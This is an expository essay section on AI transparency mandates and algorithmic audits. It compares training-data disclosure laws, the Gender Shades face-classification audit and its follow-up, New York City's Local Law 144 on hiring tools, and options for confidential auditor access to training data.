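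Laws can require companies to disclose information without ensuring that anyone checks whether it is true. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels because nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether the people in its training data gave consent or what its annotators earned.

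Disclosure can fail to improve behaviour, which is the impact gap. After American food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies are less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. AI developers can protect themselves in the same way with broad warnings. Google's California disclosure covers all its generative AI services in one brief statement that datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. This warning fits almost every model, so it does not help anyone choose between them.

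Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even detailed, accurate disclosures would not be enough, because they list what a dataset contains but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, but outsiders do not know what determines which pages are collected first. The order can favour older, well-linked pages in English from established institutions. Orr adds that developers write their documentation afterwards as a neat sequence of steps, which hides improvised decisions that someone might have challenged.

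The American health-care algorithm supports this argument, because the harm came from what its developers chose to have it predict. But if developers tidy up their accounts of what they did, they may also tidy up their reasons. Even when a law requires developers to give reasons, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, someone still has to test them.

### Who can use a disclosure

Defenders of disclosure can reply that it also disciplines companies, which have to measure their hiring rates before they can publish them. In *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, Wright and colleagues (2024) think the law is most likely to change the industry this way, by making employers stop, measure results and consider whether they need the tools at all. The evidence so far consists of employers' own claims. One company, for example, said it used such tools elsewhere but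 had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, academics, non-profit organisations and litigants, who can interpret the technical details for everyone else. Business rivals can help too. US federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over a misleading food label, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when it took Coca-Cola to court over its claims about pomegranate juice.

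However, the more useful a disclosure is to litigants, the more reason a company has to withhold it. California can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair-competition law, the likely means of enforcing AB 2013. A frank summary could lead to a copyright or privacy case that costs the company far more. Shen and colleagues therefore think that some developers may rationally choose to violate AB 2013.

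### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit that led to change, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It did not rely on the companies' disclosures. Their documentation had no information on what training data they had used or how the programs performed on existing tests.

Those existing tests were skewed. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that had long served as the standard for face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two newer collections by skin type. The US government had designed one of them, IJB-A, to be geographically diverse. Both collections had few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

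| Collection | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 1,270 | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark consists of official portraits of members of parliament, public figures whose photographs the researchers could use freely. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments have many women and because skin colour in the African and Nordic countries tends to be near opposite ends of the range. They classified people by skin type instead of race, since racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess the risk of skin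 cancer, and counted its three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators used names, titles and appearance to label each person male or female, because the programs recognised only those two categories.

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through the three programs. The table gives the share of people in each group whose sex the program got wrong.

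| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised its program as about 94% accurate, although it misclassified one in five dark-skinned women. Comparing women with men, or darker-skinned with lighter-skinned people, would have revealed only part of the problem. Face++, for instance, made very few errors on dark-skinned men, so its error rate for all darker-skinned people was 16.5%, less than half its rate for dark-skinned women.

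The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and included people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on dark-skinned women, so image quality alone could not explain the gaps. They did not identify the cause, but they suggest that the training data may have had too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a man or woman, which may correlate with skin colour.

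### What the companies did next

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, with their names removed, and the public learned their names in February 2018. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker women, May 2017 | Error for darker women, August 2018 |
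|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies also reduced their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. They did not have to trade accuracy for fairness, because so many of their errors had involved one group.

The timing suggests that the *Gender Shades* audit contributed to the changes. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their new versions, and their statements implied that they had improved the data. But they did not disclose exactly what they had changed, so outsiders could not separate the effect of new data from that of a new training method.

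The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked the first three partly for their market share, Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit. Kairos still misclassified more than a fifth of dark-skinned women, so engaging publicly was evidently not enough to fix the problem in that time.

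The companies may also have improved mainly on this kind of test. Outsiders could not download the benchmark, but they could rebuild it from the information in the paper. IBM did so and reported an error rate of 3.5% for dark-skinned women, compared with Raji and Buolamwini's 17%, but it counted only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident.

Better results on one task do not guarantee fairness on another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 programs, many of which decide whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. The correction also raised a problem of consent. To widen its data, IBM assembled a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the website Flickr, whose users had not agreed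 to have them used in face recognition.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make such audits routine. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. These employers must pay for an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city can fine them $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

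The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Its main figure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool copied the hypothetical firm's managers, the ratio for women would be 25/50, or 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet that standard or to correct a tool that falls short. Lawmakers relied on job seekers to avoid unfair employers, and on the risk of action under other discrimination laws.

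In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues verified the students' findings. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

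These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law applies only when an employer uses a tool's score as the sole factor in a decision, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, and of 26 that answered questions about the law, 23 said it did not apply to them. When an audit is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, has not yet found an auditor or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

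The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer withdrew a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers had a good reason to withhold such results, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help someone sue them for discrimination. The law also lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

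Enforcement did little to change this calculation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants had little way of knowing when to make one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how complaints were handled and how accurate the city's checks were. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the audit. The city had received two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one problem, where the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city correctly routed three of the 12 test calls the staff made to report a problem.

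The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It now has more money and staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but employers could still comply by publishing a bad audit result and continuing to use the tool.

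### Why one audit worked better than the other

In these cases, measured improvement followed specific findings about named products. General descriptions of data have no similar record of improvement, though AB 2013 and the EU summaries are still new. ImageNet's creators removed categories after a specific review of their labels, and Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after measuring its errors. A law with penalties produced some documents in New York, but they don't show whether hiring became fairer.

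Specific findings were not enough by themselves to bring about change, however. New York's audits also measure particular tools and appear on the websites of named employers. One important difference is that Buolamwini and Gebru published every company's results, good or bad, whereas an employer in New York could withhold an unfavourable audit with little risk.

*Gender Shades* was also an easy case. Anyone could send photographs to the programs and check the answers against a person's appearance. An outsider usually cannot run thousands of applications through an employer's hiring tool, or find out who would have done the job well. The press had named Microsoft and IBM alongside a competitor, and they could gain customers by fixing their products, whereas an employer who publishes a poor impact ratio mainly risks a lawsuit.

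Wright and colleagues propose changes that would make Local Law 144 more like the successful case. They say the law should cover every tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Employers should file audits in a standard format in one public place, and the city could set a minimum impact ratio. They also note that employers lack a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits over what they disclose. Such protection would encourage publication, but if too broad, it would remove one of the few pressures to fix the tool.

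### Access without publication

Companies can avoid some of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny by showing their data to an auditor or regulator in confidence. Obermeyer and colleagues had this kind of access when they studied the health-care algorithm. In New York, by contrast, neither the employer nor its auditor can normally see the training data, because a separate vendor built the tool. An audit there may reveal a low impact ratio without anyone being able to trace the cause.

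Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to training data. With membership access, a person submits a document and learns whether the data include it. This would help an author who suspects copying, but it is of little use against a prejudice spread over thousands of records. A random sample would be better for that. If a group wrote 5% of a collection, an auditor could estimate its share to within half a percentage point from about 7,300 documents, provided someone could reliably tell which ones the group wrote. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a developer could choose flattering examples. Full access would also let the auditor look for rare material and, if the developer had kept the deleted text, test the effect of filters.

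Courts can order access too. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a federal district court let copyright owners inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector who searches for exact phrases will miss paraphrases and translations. Someone who looks for prejudice by searching for a list of slurs would likewise miss stereotypes that contain none of them.

An inspector also needs to know that the data shown are the data the company used. Cryptographers are working on methods that would let a developer commit to a dataset before training, in effect by sealing a digital fingerprint of it, and later prove that the training used nothing else. These methods need exact matches, and even a trivial change to a document would change its fingerprint.

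When access is confidential, the public has to trust the inspector instead of the company. Shen and colleagues doubt that American agencies have enough AI specialists to do the inspections. Private auditors have the expertise, but the companies they inspect often pay them, and researchers studying air pollution have found that third-party auditors, as well as polluters, reported false data. The public would need to see at least the auditor's method and main results. A regulator could keep the hypothetical firm's files secret and still announce that the firm's model selects women half as often as men, and give a deadline for fixing it.
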